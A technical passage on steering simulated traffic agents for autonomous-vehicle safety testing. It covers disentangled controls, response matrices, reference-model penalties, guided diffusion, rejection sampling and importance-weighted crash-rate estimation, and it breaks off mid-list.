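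Locatello and colleagues prove that no such method can guarantee disentanglement without assumptions about the model and the data. Any two or more independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new coordinate depends on every factor, yet the coordinates keep the same distribution and the model produces the same data.

Suppose that drivers differ in preferred speed s and headway h, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. Now define

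a = (s + h)/√2 and b = (s − h)/√2

Like s and h, a and b are independent and normally distributed. A policy that receives a and b can recover s and h and then drive exactly as before. No amount of recorded driving can show which pair the model should use, but the choice matters to a tester because raising s by 1 changes only speed, while raising a by 1 changes speed and headway by 0.71 each.

In practice, a method could still find the right coordinates because of the network's design or the structure of the data. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to identify the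 well-disentangled models without labels.

In the same experiments, most of the methods made randomly drawn coordinates less correlated as the penalty grew, but the encoder's means became more correlated. This matters for copying a driver's personality from a recording, because a tester would normally use the means.

### What a hundred labels change

Labels can rule out coordinates that mix several factors. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models and found that 100 labelled images were enough to identify well-disentangled ones. Sorting each factor into at most five levels or replacing a tenth of the labels with random values did little harm. Labelling only two of the factors worked less well but still helped. Using the labels during training gave better results than using them only to choose between finished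 models.

Traffic data should be easier to label than images, because a program can calculate speed and headway from any log. The separate returns in CtRL-Sim already work this way, and the designers named these controls in advance. Labelling a trait such as impatience needs human judgment, but people may find it easier to say which of two drivers is more impatient than to score each one. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses when such rankings, or pairs of examples that share a factor, are enough to guarantee disentanglement.

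Labels can't recover information that a model has discarded. In the oval-track test, a classifier trained with labels scored 0.95 on the driving data but only 0.22 on the codes of a variational autoencoder. A tester who wants a headway control should therefore check that headway can be predicted from the personality vector before searching for the right coordinate.

### Finding a direction after training

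If a model is already trained, a tester can look for useful directions in its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. Taş and Wagner (2024) did this in *Words in Motion* with transformers that forecast traffic. To build a speed control, they collected the hidden states for slow and fast road users, took the differences, and found the one direction that captured most of the variation in them. Adding a multiple of this direction, called a control vector, to the hidden states makes the predicted motion faster or slower without retraining.

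They also built control vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features. On the Waymo data, this gave the speed control a convenient scale, on which a setting of −50 slowed the forecast by roughly 50%. When they halved the recorded future speeds in one test, the −50 setting reduced the average error of the best of six forecasts from 3.27 to 1.17 metres.

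A speed control with a convenient scale can still affect more than speed. The speed and acceleration vectors were only 11.5° apart, so they were almost the same control. With the sparse autoencoder, the speed control's response became more linear, but the angle shrank to 9.5°. The vector that turns a pedestrian into a vehicle was also within 11° of the speed vector. Taş and Wagner consider this unsurprising, since all three changes go with faster motion, but a tester can't use these vectors to change acceleration alone.

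They tested forecasts, not agents in closed loop. A closed-loop simulation would apply the vector again at every step, even after the car had slowed down, so a setting that halves the speed of one forecast might gradually bring a simulated car to a stop.

Later work applies sparse autoencoders to models that drive the automated vehicle itself, and a tester could use the same method on an agent's policy. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, found features that respond to a car ahead. Changing these features affected the model's collision scores, as expected, but also its score for obeying traffic lights. They attribute this to the data, in which a close car ahead often means a junction is near. A feature found by a sparse autoencoder can therefore be easy to name and still have side effects, because the model learned to link two things that often occur together.

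More features don't necessarily help either. In the same study, a dictionary of 256 features represented speed, acceleration and the driving command more clearly than comparable dictionaries with 64 or 1,024. With too many features, information about speed was spread over several of them.

### Filling in a response matrix

Whichever method produced the coordinates, the tester can measure what each one does with a table like the one that Lu and colleagues filled in for their four controls. A response matrix records visible behaviours instead of returns, in standard deviations:

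1. Choose the behaviours to measure, such as headway, speed and number of lane changes, and calculate how much each varies between logged drivers in similar scenes.
2. Move one coordinate by a fixed amount, and compare the driving with an unchanged run of the same scenes and random numbers.
3. Divide the average change in each behaviour by its standard deviation, and enter the results as one row of the matrix.
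4. Repeat for the other coordinates and for several step sizes.

An invented matrix might look like this:

| Coordinate moved | Headway | Speed | Lane changes | Largest effect as share of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 67% (headway) |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.9 | +0.4 | 60% (speed) |
| 3 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.2 | 70% (speed) |

In the first row, the effect sizes add up to 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.2, so headway accounts for 0.8/1.2, or 67%, of the coordinate's effect. The third row has the highest share, but its coordinate adds little because coordinate 2 already controls speed. The columns also show that no coordinate gives much control over lane changes.

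The share depends on which behaviours the tester includes. If the first row also included the gap in metres, which might change by 0.7, the share for headway would fall to 42%, although the agent would drive as before. The share also doesn't show how strong a control is, since effects of 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01 also give 67%. And averaging can hide a control's effect. A control that lengthens headways in half the scenes and shortens them equally in the other half has an average effect of zero.

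Some side effects are unavoidable. A car travelling at 20 m/s, one second behind another, has to drop back 20 metres to follow at two seconds. To do that within an eight-second rollout, it has to drive 2.5 m/s slower on average. The headway control must therefore affect speed here, so the tester should measure speed after the gap has settled, or on an empty road.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, carried out much the same test on a planner that drives from camera images. They increased each of 340 features in turn, in the 64 scenes where it was most active, and measured six outputs in standard deviations. These were the best features for three aspects of driving:

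| Target | Effect (standard deviations) | Share on target (%) | Scenes with a consistent response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.72 | 72 | 100 |
| Sideways displacement | 0.43 | 85 | 95 |
| Curvature | 0.47 | 74 | 64 |

So some features in a driving model have mostly one effect. But these are the best of 340, and the researchers chose them using the same scenes they report scores for, so the scores would probably be lower in new scenes. They also tested only increases, and only in open loop.

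Their results also show why a tester has to move a coordinate to find out what it does. They compared each feature's correlation with the planner's outputs in ordinary driving to the effect of increasing that feature. The correlation and the effect had the same sign for 57% of the features for braking, little better than chance, and for 40% for curvature. A tester who named the controls from correlations alone would often get the direction wrong.

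Published disentanglement scores mostly rely on such correlations. Several of them start from a matrix of how well each coordinate predicts each factor and then summarise it in one number, as Locatello and colleagues explain in their study of few labels. A tester can apply the same formulas to the response matrix, but they give very different results. For the first row of the invented matrix:

| Summary | First row | Equal effects on all three behaviours |
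|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest effect | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Gini coefficient, as Motzkus and Bernhard use it | 0.58 | 0 |
| One minus normalised entropy, as in the DCI score | 0.25 | 0 |

The same control can score 0.25, which may sound poor, or 0.67, which may sound good. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also reports that a model can count as disentangled by one published score but not by another. It is therefore better to publish the whole matrix and use a summary score only to compare models tested on the same behaviours.

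### The same coordinate on a motorway and at a junction

A coordinate that controls headway on a motorway may do something else at a junction, where there is often no car ahead to follow. The tester should fill in a separate matrix for each type of road and compare the rows. If a coordinate lengthens headways by 0.8 standard deviations on the motorway but mainly lowers speed at junctions, the tester should include both effects in its label or use it only on motorways.

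A control's scale can also change from one dataset to another. Taş and Wagner trained the same type of model on two datasets and built a speed control for each without a sparse autoencoder. They measured how closely the relationship between the setting and the change in speed followed a straight line, with 1 being a perfect fit. The result was 0.97 on the Waymo data and 0.28 on Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded traffic. A setting that raises speed by 10% in a model trained on one dataset may therefore have no predictable effect in a model trained on another.

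Before comparing matrices, the tester needs to decide whether the control represents a behaviour or a trait. A headway control should change headway wherever there is a car to follow. An impatience control may shorten headways on a motorway and make the agent accept smaller gaps at a junction, so the tester should expect different rows. For a trait, the tester should write down the expected effects for each type of road before running the test, because otherwise almost any pattern could pass as impatience.

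### Combinations that describe nobody

The response matrix measures the effect of changing one coordinate at a time, so it can't show whether a combination of settings is realistic. Keeping combinations realistic is the main difficulty with separate controls. Someone who likes to drive fast may also tend to follow closely, so a simulator that sets speed and headway independently can produce drivers who are rare in real traffic.

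Suppose that preferred speed and headway are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.6. This figure is invented, and a tester would have to estimate the real one from logs. For a driver who is x standard deviations above average in speed and y in headway, a measure of how unusual the combination is would be

D² = (x² + 1.2xy + y²) / 0.64

and the share of drivers who are at least as unusual is exp(−D²/2). A driver who is two standard deviations faster than average and leaves gaps two standard deviations shorter has a D² of 5, and about one driver in 12 is that unusual. If the same driver leaves gaps two standard deviations *longer*, D² is 20, and the figure is one in 22,000. Yet a simulator that draws the two settings independently produces both drivers equally often.

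Training for statistical independence doesn't solve this. If speed and headway are correlated among real drivers, coordinates that match them one to one must be correlated too. A model with independent coordinates has to mix speed and headway, for example by using one coordinate for both speed and the headway that usually goes with it. Raising that coordinate by 1 would raise speed by 1 and lower headway by 0.6, so only 62.5% of its effect would be on speed. This control looks worse in the response matrix, but it produces a more typical fast driver.

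The tester can have both controllability and realism if the controls have separate effects but their settings aren't drawn independently. The simplest way is to copy all the settings together from one logged driver. To request a fast driver, the tester can instead fix the speed and draw the headway from drivers who travel at about that speed. In the invented example, drivers two standard deviations faster than average have headways that average 1.2 standard deviations below the overall mean, with a spread of 0.8 standard deviations.

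Sometimes the tester needs an unusual combination of settings, for instance to find out whether speed or headway causes a failure. The tester can reasonably change one setting and hold the other fixed, but should check how many logged drivers come close to each combination. The number per combination falls quickly as controls are added, because four controls with five levels each already give 625 combinations. The tester should also check the resulting behaviour, because the policy may drive strangely even with a common combination.

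Traffic and short recordings can both distort estimates of how traits go together. A car in a queue is slow and close to the one in front whatever its driver prefers, so the tester should compare drivers only in similar traffic. Short recordings give noisy estimates of each driver's habits, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. If half of the measured variation in both speed and headway were noise, a true correlation of −0.6 would appear as −0.3. The fast driver with long gaps would then seem to be one in 300 drivers instead of one in 22,000, and the tester might accept a driver who resembles almost nobody on the road.

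## Training and running agents so that control costs less realism

Even when each control has one clear effect, a request can make an agent drive in a way no person would. Developers can reduce this problem during training, which takes computing time once and affects every later rollout. Testers can also reduce it while the simulation runs, but this takes computing time in every test. Each method addresses only some causes of unrealistic driving.

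### A penalty for leaving a reference model

One remedy in training is to limit how far steering can move the policy away from a reference model of logged driving. The policy π_θ then maximises

J(θ) = E[control reward] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The control reward is high when the agent does what the tester asked. The KL divergence measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from those of the reference model π_ref, and β sets how much this difference costs. For a single decision in which action a earns reward r(a), the best policy is

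π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is tilting with κ = 1/β, applied to actions instead of returns.

Suppose the reference model gives late cut-ins a probability of 1%, and a late cut-in earns a reward of 1 while anything else earns 0. The agent then cuts in late 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. It cuts in late far more often than people do, but because every late cut-in earns the same reward, it chooses among them in the same proportions as the reference model. This is close to the definition of realism given the request. However, if the reference model was trained on few late cut-ins and predicts them inaccurately, the agent copies its errors.

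The direction of the divergence also matters. If an agent swerves in 10% of its steps, where the reference model gives a swerve a probability of one in a million, and otherwise drives like the reference model, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) is 1.06 but KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) is only 0.11. If the reference model has instead learned that people brake 70% of the time and coast 30%, an agent that always brakes has a KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) of 0.36 and an infinite KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) is therefore better at preventing actions that people almost never take, and KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) is better at preserving variety.

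### SPACeR

SPACeR, the anchored self-play method by Chang and colleagues, uses the first direction. Its reference is a tokenised motion model, which builds each path by choosing short pieces of motion from a fixed list of 200. The agents choose from the same list, so the program can calculate the divergence exactly by summing 200 terms. The reference model takes the whole scene as input, while each agent observes only what is within 50 metres.

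The reference model can influence training in two ways. One is the KL penalty. The other is the likelihood reward described earlier, α · log π_ref(a | s) for each action. These were the main results on a sample of Waymo's validation scenes:

| Model | RMM | Kinematic score | Collisions (%) | Off the road (%) | Scenes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without a reference | 0.710 | 0.327 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 212 |
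| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.411 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 212 |
| Imitation model (CAT-K) | 0.766 | 0.490 | 6 | 9 | 22.5 |

The penalty made the agents' speeds and accelerations more human-like but hardly changed how often they crashed. SPACeR is still less realistic than the imitation model it learned from, but it collides less. It also runs about nine times as fast because its network has about 65,000 parameters instead of 3.2 million.

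The reference model doesn't have to be very good. SPACeR reached 0.732 on the RMM with a small reference model that scored only 0.636. One reason may be that the penalty only pulls the agents towards human driving, while the task reward corrects some of the reference model's mistakes.

The useful range of β depends on the reference model. When Chang and colleagues used a behaviour-cloning model, values above 0.01 made training unstable. With the tokenised model, values up to 1.0 gave similar results. Training took 24 to 48 hours on one GPU, excluding the time to train the reference model, which learned from about 500,000 scenes. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a self-play system that uses no human data, cites this dependence on logs as a difference between SPACeR and methods that need no demonstrations.

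### Thirty minutes of human driving

The reference model can also learn from much less data. Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) trained one on the recording car's driving in 200 nine-second scenes, or 30 minutes of data. They then trained agents by self-play for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, using a penalty in the second direction with a weight of 0.075. This took 15 hours on one consumer GPU.

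They tested the agents among replayed human drivers, among copies of themselves and among rule-based cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other road user was in front of it and the agent was moving towards them:

| Test | No human data (%) | 30 minutes (%) | Imitation model, full dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions, replayed humans | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
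| Leaves the road, replayed humans | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Collisions among copies | 1.0 | 0.2 | 6.1 |
| At-fault collisions, replayed humans, 200 hard scenes | 4.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| At-fault collisions, rule-based cars, 200 hard scenes | 3.8 | 2.8 | – |

In the hard scenes, the human data helped more among replayed people than among rule-based cars, as one would expect if the agents had learned some human conventions. Crashes were also milder. The share in which speed changed by more than 15 mph at impact fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The higher off-road rate could be chance, since the two rates have errors of 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points.

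None of these tests included people who could react, and Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to real roads. They describe the 30 minutes as manual driving by an expert, although some of the recording car's driving may have been autonomous.

The penalised agents keep longer distances and avoid cutting in, which makes ordinary traffic more realistic but may make it harder for a tester to produce a late cut-in. Neither this study nor SPACeR measured how the penalty affects off-record requests. The code for the 30-minute agents has an input for the penalty weight, but the researchers kept it fixed. If they varied it in training, a tester could use one policy to measure how control and realism change with the weight.

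### Closed-loop fine-tuning with CAT-K

Imitation models start close to human driving but can drift as small errors build up. One remedy is to let the model make errors in training and teach it to recover, but this can go wrong if the model makes a different choice from the recorded driver. If the driver turned left and the simulated car went straight on, training the car to return to the recorded path would teach it to cut across the junction.

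Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, avoid this with a method called CAT-K, short for "closest among top-K". Their model chooses from 2,048 half-second pieces of motion. At each step of a training rollout:

1. The model ranks the pieces by probability, and the program keeps the 32 likeliest.
2. From these 32, the program picks the piece that ends closest to the next logged position, and moves the car accordingly.
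3. The program also finds which of all 2,048 pieces would have ended closest to the log, and trains the model to choose that one.

The car therefore makes errors typical of the model but still turns left where the driver did. Increasing K, the number of pieces kept, lets the car follow the log more closely. With K = 1, it always follows the model's first choice, and with K = 2,048 it follows the log as closely as the list allows.

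Fine-tuning with CAT-K raised the RMM of a model with 7 million parameters from 0.7591 to 0.7702, above the 0.7614 of a version with 102 million. Careful tuning without CAT-K reached 0.7671, so some of the gain came from better settings elsewhere. On a small validation set, K = 32 raised the original model's score from 0.7581 to 0.7616, but K = 5 lowered it to 0.7423. Adding random noise to the logged paths, which takes less computation and also shows a model some errors, lowered the score slightly. The fine-tuning took about 26 hours on eight A100 GPUs, after about 54 hours of ordinary training.

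CAT-K can make a model worse when training data is scarce. Cornelisse and colleagues applied it to a model trained on 30 minutes of driving, and the collision rate rose from 9.5% to 13.4% when the model controlled every agent. A likely reason is that a weak model's 32 most likely pieces often don't include what the driver did.

For steered agents, the bigger limitation of CAT-K is that it needs a logged path to return to, which an off-record request doesn't have. CAT-K can teach an agent to carry out a logged request without drifting, but it can't teach it to make a turn that the driver never made. Reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't need such a path. For example, Ahmadi and colleagues reward their agents for both realism and reaching goals. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* puts a stage of reinforcement learning between two supervised ones and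 reports an RMM of 0.7858. But both methods train agents towards the metric used to score them, so a high score is weaker evidence that the driving is realistic.

### Adding rare cases to the training data

If the log contains too few late cut-ins, the most direct remedy is to record more or to sample the existing ones more often during training. If one example in a thousand is a late cut-in, sampling each of these 50 times as often raises their share of the training examples to almost 5%.

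Developers can do this without distorting the steered driving if they select examples only by the situation and the condition. The proportions of actions for a given situation and request, π(a | o, c), then stay the same. If developers instead select late cut-ins that ended in a near-crash, the policy learns to produce near-crashes when asked for late cut-ins. Unsteered agents may start to cut in too often, so they need separate care. Repeating the same 44 drivers adds no variety, and the policy may memorise them.

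Generated cases are cheaper, but a policy trained on them can learn the simulator's artefacts. Suppose that 10% of generated merges contain a senseless swerve, and that half of these end in a crash, compared with 5% of the other merges. If a developer keeps only the crashes, the share of merges that contain the swerve rises from 10% to 53%.

Fine-tuning CtRL-Sim on generated crashes made its agents easier to steer towards collisions but less realistic, even when steered towards good driving. Developers should therefore compare generated cases with real near-crashes before adding them to the training data, mix them with ordinary driving, and test the agent only against recorded cases. In *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024), a teacher policy generates scenes that are difficult for a student policy. As a safeguard, training keeps both policies close to the recorded data.

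### Limiting requests to what drivers did in similar scenes

The simplest remedy at run time is to refuse requests that the data doesn't support. A tester can look up, say, the 200 recorded scenes most similar to the current one, measure the gaps that drivers accepted in them, and only request gaps within that range. The courtesy model described earlier works in a similar way, and it was far more accurate for requests within the range it predicted to be possible for the scene.

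*ECoSim* takes whole requests from similar scenes, because arbitrary requests often produce implausible driving. It represents each agent's surroundings as a list of numbers, removes candidates whose motion the target car could not continue from its current state, and ranks the rest by similarity. This matching roughly halved collisions in its tests of rare manoeuvres.

Copying a complete request also avoids combinations of settings that no driver has. If several agents need requests, the tester can copy all the requests from one recorded scene so that they fit together.

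This remedy avoids requests where data is thin, so the tester loses some control. If none of the 200 drivers left a half-second gap, up to 1.5% of drivers might still do so (at 95% confidence), and the limit would exclude them all. Two scenes can also look similar but differ in an important detail, such as a car close behind. The tester should record every request that the limit changed or refused. Otherwise, the tester could report that a test covered half-second gaps when the agents never received such a request.

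### Guided diffusion

A diffusion model generates a path by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Guidance nudges the path towards a tester's request at each step, so the tester can add a new kind of request without retraining the model. *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2022) applies this to traffic in a system called CTG. CTG generates a sequence of accelerations and turning rates in 100 steps, and a simple vehicle model converts them into positions.

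The tester writes the request as a score J that is higher when the path satisfies it better. For a speed limit, J could be the smallest margin below the limit at any moment. At each step, the network predicts the average μ of the next, slightly cleaner path, and the program moves it uphill on the score:

μ ← μ + α · ∇J(μ)

The program can repeat this several times before the next denoising step. It also clips the total change to a limit tied to the amount of noise at that step. The guidance strength α, the number of repeats and the clipping together determine how much control the tester gets and how much realism is lost.

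In a simplified case, suppose that speeds on a street are normally distributed with an average of 10 m/s and a standard deviation of 2, and that J is simply the speed. Guidance of strength α, applied exactly, raises the average by 4α:

| Guidance strength | Average speed (m/s) | Share of real drivers at least that fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 16% |
| 1 | 14 | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 16 | 0.13% |
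| 2.5 | 20 | 1 in 3.5 million |

The speed rises steadily, but the share of comparable drivers falls sharply, so a tester who watched only the speed could not tell where the data runs out. Zhong and colleagues accept that some conflict between control and realism is inherent, for example when a user wants a car to drive much faster or slower than the speed limit in a city.

Guidance can also act on several cars at once. CTG's network generates each car's path separately, but the paths can be denoised together so that guidance pushes them apart when the cars would collide. This may reduce conflicts between requests, though it can't specify which human convention the cars should follow.

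Later systems change where and how the guidance acts. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) scores the network's prediction of the finished path, which should make measures such as gaps and speeds more meaningful in the early, noisy steps. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) guides a compressed version of the paths to save time. *Causal Composition Diffusion Model for Closed-loop Traffic Generation* (2024) reviews systems that guide with plain language, adversarial goals or game theory.

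Computing time is a serious drawback. A simulator that replans twice a second with 100 denoising steps needs 1,600 network evaluations for an eight-second scene, before any extra work for guidance. The score J can also fail because it includes only what the tester specified. If J measures the gap at a single moment, the easiest way to raise J may be a sudden swerve at that moment. The tester should therefore increase α gradually and stop when features that J doesn't include, such as sideways acceleration, go outside the range of human driving.

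### Drawing many rollouts and keeping a few

The last remedy is rejection sampling, in which the tester runs an unsteered model many times and keeps only the rollouts that satisfy the request and pass a plausibility threshold. Apart from the effect of the threshold, the kept rollouts follow the model's own distribution of late cut-ins, so any unrealistic driving in them comes from the model and not from steering.

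Suppose that 3% of rollouts contain a late cut-in and that two-thirds of these pass the threshold. Then 2% qualify, and the tester needs 1/0.02 = 50 rollouts on average to get one. But 50 rollouts don't guarantee success, since the chance of at least one qualifying is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If 2% of rollouts contain a usable cut-in, a tester needs 50 rollouts on average to get one, and 149 for a 95% chance of at least one. A test with 100 usable cut-ins takes about 5,000 rollouts, or less than four minutes at 22.5 scenes per second, the speed of the imitation model in SPACeR's comparison. If only one rollout in a million qualifies, getting a single usable one takes about 12 hours on average at the same speed. If two agents must each perform an independent 2% behaviour in the same scene, the average rises from 50 rollouts to 2,500.

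Mild steering can reduce the number of rollouts needed to find one that qualifies. If it raises the qualifying share from 2% to 20%, the average falls from 50 rollouts to five, though the steering may also affect the rollouts that are kept.

The tester should base the threshold on real drivers, for example by scoring real late cut-ins with a reference model and choosing a threshold that 95% of them pass. A threshold based on all driving would mostly keep the mildest cut-ins. The real cut-ins should also come from scenes with similar speeds, because Zhang and colleagues found that the best distance threshold for filtering training rollouts varies with the situation.

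The selection rule should depend only on what the agent does. If the rule requires a gap of less than a second at the end of the lane change, it favours rollouts in which the vehicle under test sped up or failed to make room, so the test over-represents the failures it is meant to count. It is safer to measure the gap when the agent starts to move across, before the vehicle under test can react.

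### Which remedy for which symptom

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents rush to their goals, or drive well only among copies of themselves | The reward leaves human habits out | KL penalty towards a reference model | Weaker response to rare requests |
| Driving is normal at first, then gets worse | Errors build up | CAT-K or reinforcement fine-tuning | Computing time; CAT-K needs a logged path and enough data |
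| The agent swerves or brakes as soon as an unusual request takes effect | Too few examples | More recorded cases, or a limit on requests | Data collection, or a smaller range of tests |
| The agent waits at green lights or brakes for nothing | The condition contains the future | Robust Type Conditioning | Retraining with a discriminator |
| Agents behave well alone but clash when several are steered | Requests that don't fit together | Copy all requests from one recorded scene | Fewer combinations to test |
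| The agent meets the request with an odd manoeuvre | Guidance outweighs the model | Lower guidance strength, or rejection sampling | Less control, or many discarded rollouts |
| The agent drives normally but rarely gets the requested outcome | The outcome depends on other drivers | Request an action instead, or use rejection sampling | Selection can favour failures by the vehicle under test |

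## Reading a safety test run against steered agents

A tester can use crashes with steered agents to find faults in the vehicle under test or to help estimate its crash rate. One avoidable crash after a plausible late cut-in is enough to show that the vehicle can fail in a situation it might meet on the road, even if very few people merge that way. Estimating a crash rate also requires knowing how often people make such a cut-in.

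### From simulated crashes to a crash rate

Suppose that late cut-ins occur in 0.1% of a vehicle's real encounters with other cars. A tester simulates 5,000 encounters and forces a late cut-in in 20% of them. Of these 1,000 cut-ins, 40 end in a crash, and none of the other 4,000 encounters do. The raw crash rate is 800 per 100,000 encounters, but the simulation contains 200 times as many late cut-ins as the road does. Each crash therefore gets a weight of 0.001/0.2, or 0.005:

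40 × 0.005 / 5,000 = 0.00004

This is 4 crashes per 100,000 encounters. Without steering, the tester would have needed about a million encounters to see 40 crashes.

If half of the crashes came from manoeuvres that no human makes, those 20 get a weight of zero and the estimate falls from 4 to 2, provided that nearly all the cut-ins that ended safely were plausible. If half of all 1,000 cut-ins were implausible, including those 20 crashes, the other 500 would have to represent all real late cut-ins, so their weights would double and the estimate would be 4 again. The tester therefore has to check the plausibility of a sample of safe runs as well as the crashes.

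The estimate also assumes that ordinary encounters cause no crashes. At 95% confidence, 4,000 encounters without a crash are compatible with a rate of up to 75 per 100,000, far more than the cut-ins contribute. The test supports the claim that late cut-ins add about 4 crashes per 100,000 encounters, but it provides little evidence about the vehicle's total crash rate. The tester would need about 300,000 crash-free ordinary encounters to show that they add less than 1 crash per 100,000.

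To compare the result with human drivers, the tester has to convert encounters into kilometres and then choose a human crash rate for the same kind of road and the same definition of a crash. Published rates differ widely. Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) cite one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for the United States and one crash per 24,800 km for San Francisco.

### Importance weighting

The general method is called importance weighting. The tester draws rollouts from a steered distribution q and corrects for how often each would occur in natural driving, P:

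crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ_i W(x_i) · crash_i, with W(x) = Π_k P(u_k | s_k) / q(u_k | s_k)

Here crash_i is 1 if rollout i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, s_k is the situation at step k, and u_k is the other cars' actions at that step. The actions of the vehicle under test don't appear in the weight because that vehicle runs the same software in both cases.

A single weight for all late cut-ins is correct only if the simulated ones are as varied as the real ones. Suppose that half of the simulated cut-ins leave a gap of less than half a second, compared with 5% of real late cut-ins, and that these cause 36 of the 40 crashes:

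| Gap | Share of real late cut-ins | Share of simulated ones | Weight | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under half a second | 5% | 50% | 0.0005 | 36 | 0.018 |
| Longer | 95% | 50% | 0.0095 | 4 | 0.038 |

The estimate is now 0.056/5,000, or 1.1 crashes per 100,000 encounters instead of 4. Most of the estimate comes from four crashes, so it is also much less certain.

The method makes three demands on the tester:

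- **Coverage:** The steered agents must have some chance of producing every crash that could happen in natural driving.
- **Known frequencies:** The tester needs P, and any error in it passes straight into the result. The Waymo dataset can't supply it directly, because its makers selected scenes for their interactions. A reference model can assign a probability to every action, but its estimates for rare actions are unreliable. If it gives a swerve a probability of one in a million when the true figure is one in a hundred million, crashes caused by that swerve count a hundred times too much.
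- **Stable weights:** The weight is a product over all steps, so small differences multiply. If steering typically makes each action about a third more or less likely than in natural driving, and these changes are independent, then after 80 steps a set of 5,000 rollouts is worth only about four unweighted ones.

### A test with thousands of times fewer runs

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, keep the weights stable by steering as little as possible. Their simulated cars follow a model of natural driving except at critical moments, so every ratio in the product is 1 the rest of the time. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a hostile move, and the probabilities of that car's other actions keep their natural proportions.

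The network learns only from critical moments, since the rest contain almost no information about crashes. In the basic test, on 400 metres of two-lane motorway, training skipped 99.78% of all steps. The reward favours runs that make the final estimate less variable, not simply runs that cause crashes. A variant whose crash rate rose sharply during training underestimated the true rate, possibly because it concentrated on a few kinds of crash and missed others.

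In that basic test, the steered traffic caused a crash in 0.32% of runs, compared with 0.000016% in the natural-driving simulation, so the raw figure was about 20,000 times too high. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, including for separate types of crash. The natural simulation ran about 234 million times, but its crash rate implies only about 37 crashes, too few for the comparison to reveal a small bias.

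Feng and colleagues needed 91,000 steered runs, instead of 190 million natural ones, to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The steered runs would contain about 290 crashes, compared with 30 in the natural runs. More crashes are needed because crashes with unequal weights carry less information. The reduction was similar at a German roundabout, where 3,760 runs replaced 8.9 million. The team also drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks, and reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests.

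"Unbiased" here means that the method gives the same answer on average as the simulation of natural driving. That answer can still differ from what happens on real roads, because the simulation covers moving vehicles and road layout but leaves out factors such as weather, and weighting can't correct errors in how the natural driving model represents people.

### Attackers nobody meets and drivers who always yield

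An agent can mislead a test by being too hostile or too accommodating. In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues produced overly hostile agents by training eight surrounding cars purely to make the automated vehicle crash. In one case, a car cut in from the right, another changed lanes behind it on the left and a third accelerated from behind on the right, together boxing the vehicle in. Human drivers make each of these moves, so a tester who judged the cars one at a time might accept the scene, even though three strangers would be unlikely to coordinate them.

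Such failures waste engineers' time, and fixing them can make the vehicle worse. Suppose engineers respond to swerves that real drivers never make by having the vehicle brake whenever a neighbouring car drifts 20 centimetres towards the line. If one real driver in 200 drifts that far without changing lanes, the vehicle will brake needlessly about 500 times in 100,000 encounters.

Simulated drivers that accommodate the vehicle under test can hide its faults. Suppose the vehicle pulls out too close to oncoming traffic in 50 of 1,000 merges. If one real driver in ten doesn't brake in time, this fault will cause five crashes on the road, but it will cause none in a simulator where every driver brakes promptly, and the vehicle will pass. One source of such agents is training policies together for a shared objective. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* notes that these policies learn to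 cooperate and their traffic becomes uneventful.

Weighting can remove the first error, because a tester who recognises an implausible attack can give it a weight of zero. It can't remove the second, because a crash that the agents always prevent never appears in the simulation. The tester has to search the safe runs for crashes that the agents prevented. A good start is to collect runs in which an agent braked hard to avoid the vehicle under test, then repeat them with the agent's reaction delayed by a second. If many of the repeated runs end in a crash, the vehicle depends on other drivers being alert.

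### Reactions that no log contains

A log shows how people reacted to what the recording car did, but not what the driver behind would have done if the recording car had braked instead. Rahmani and colleagues call the ability to respond correctly to such changes "counterfactual validity under intervention" and list it among the requirements of traffic simulation that earlier surveys had not fully covered.

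The tester can probe it by disturbing the vehicle on purpose:

1. Let the vehicle follow its logged path up to a chosen moment.
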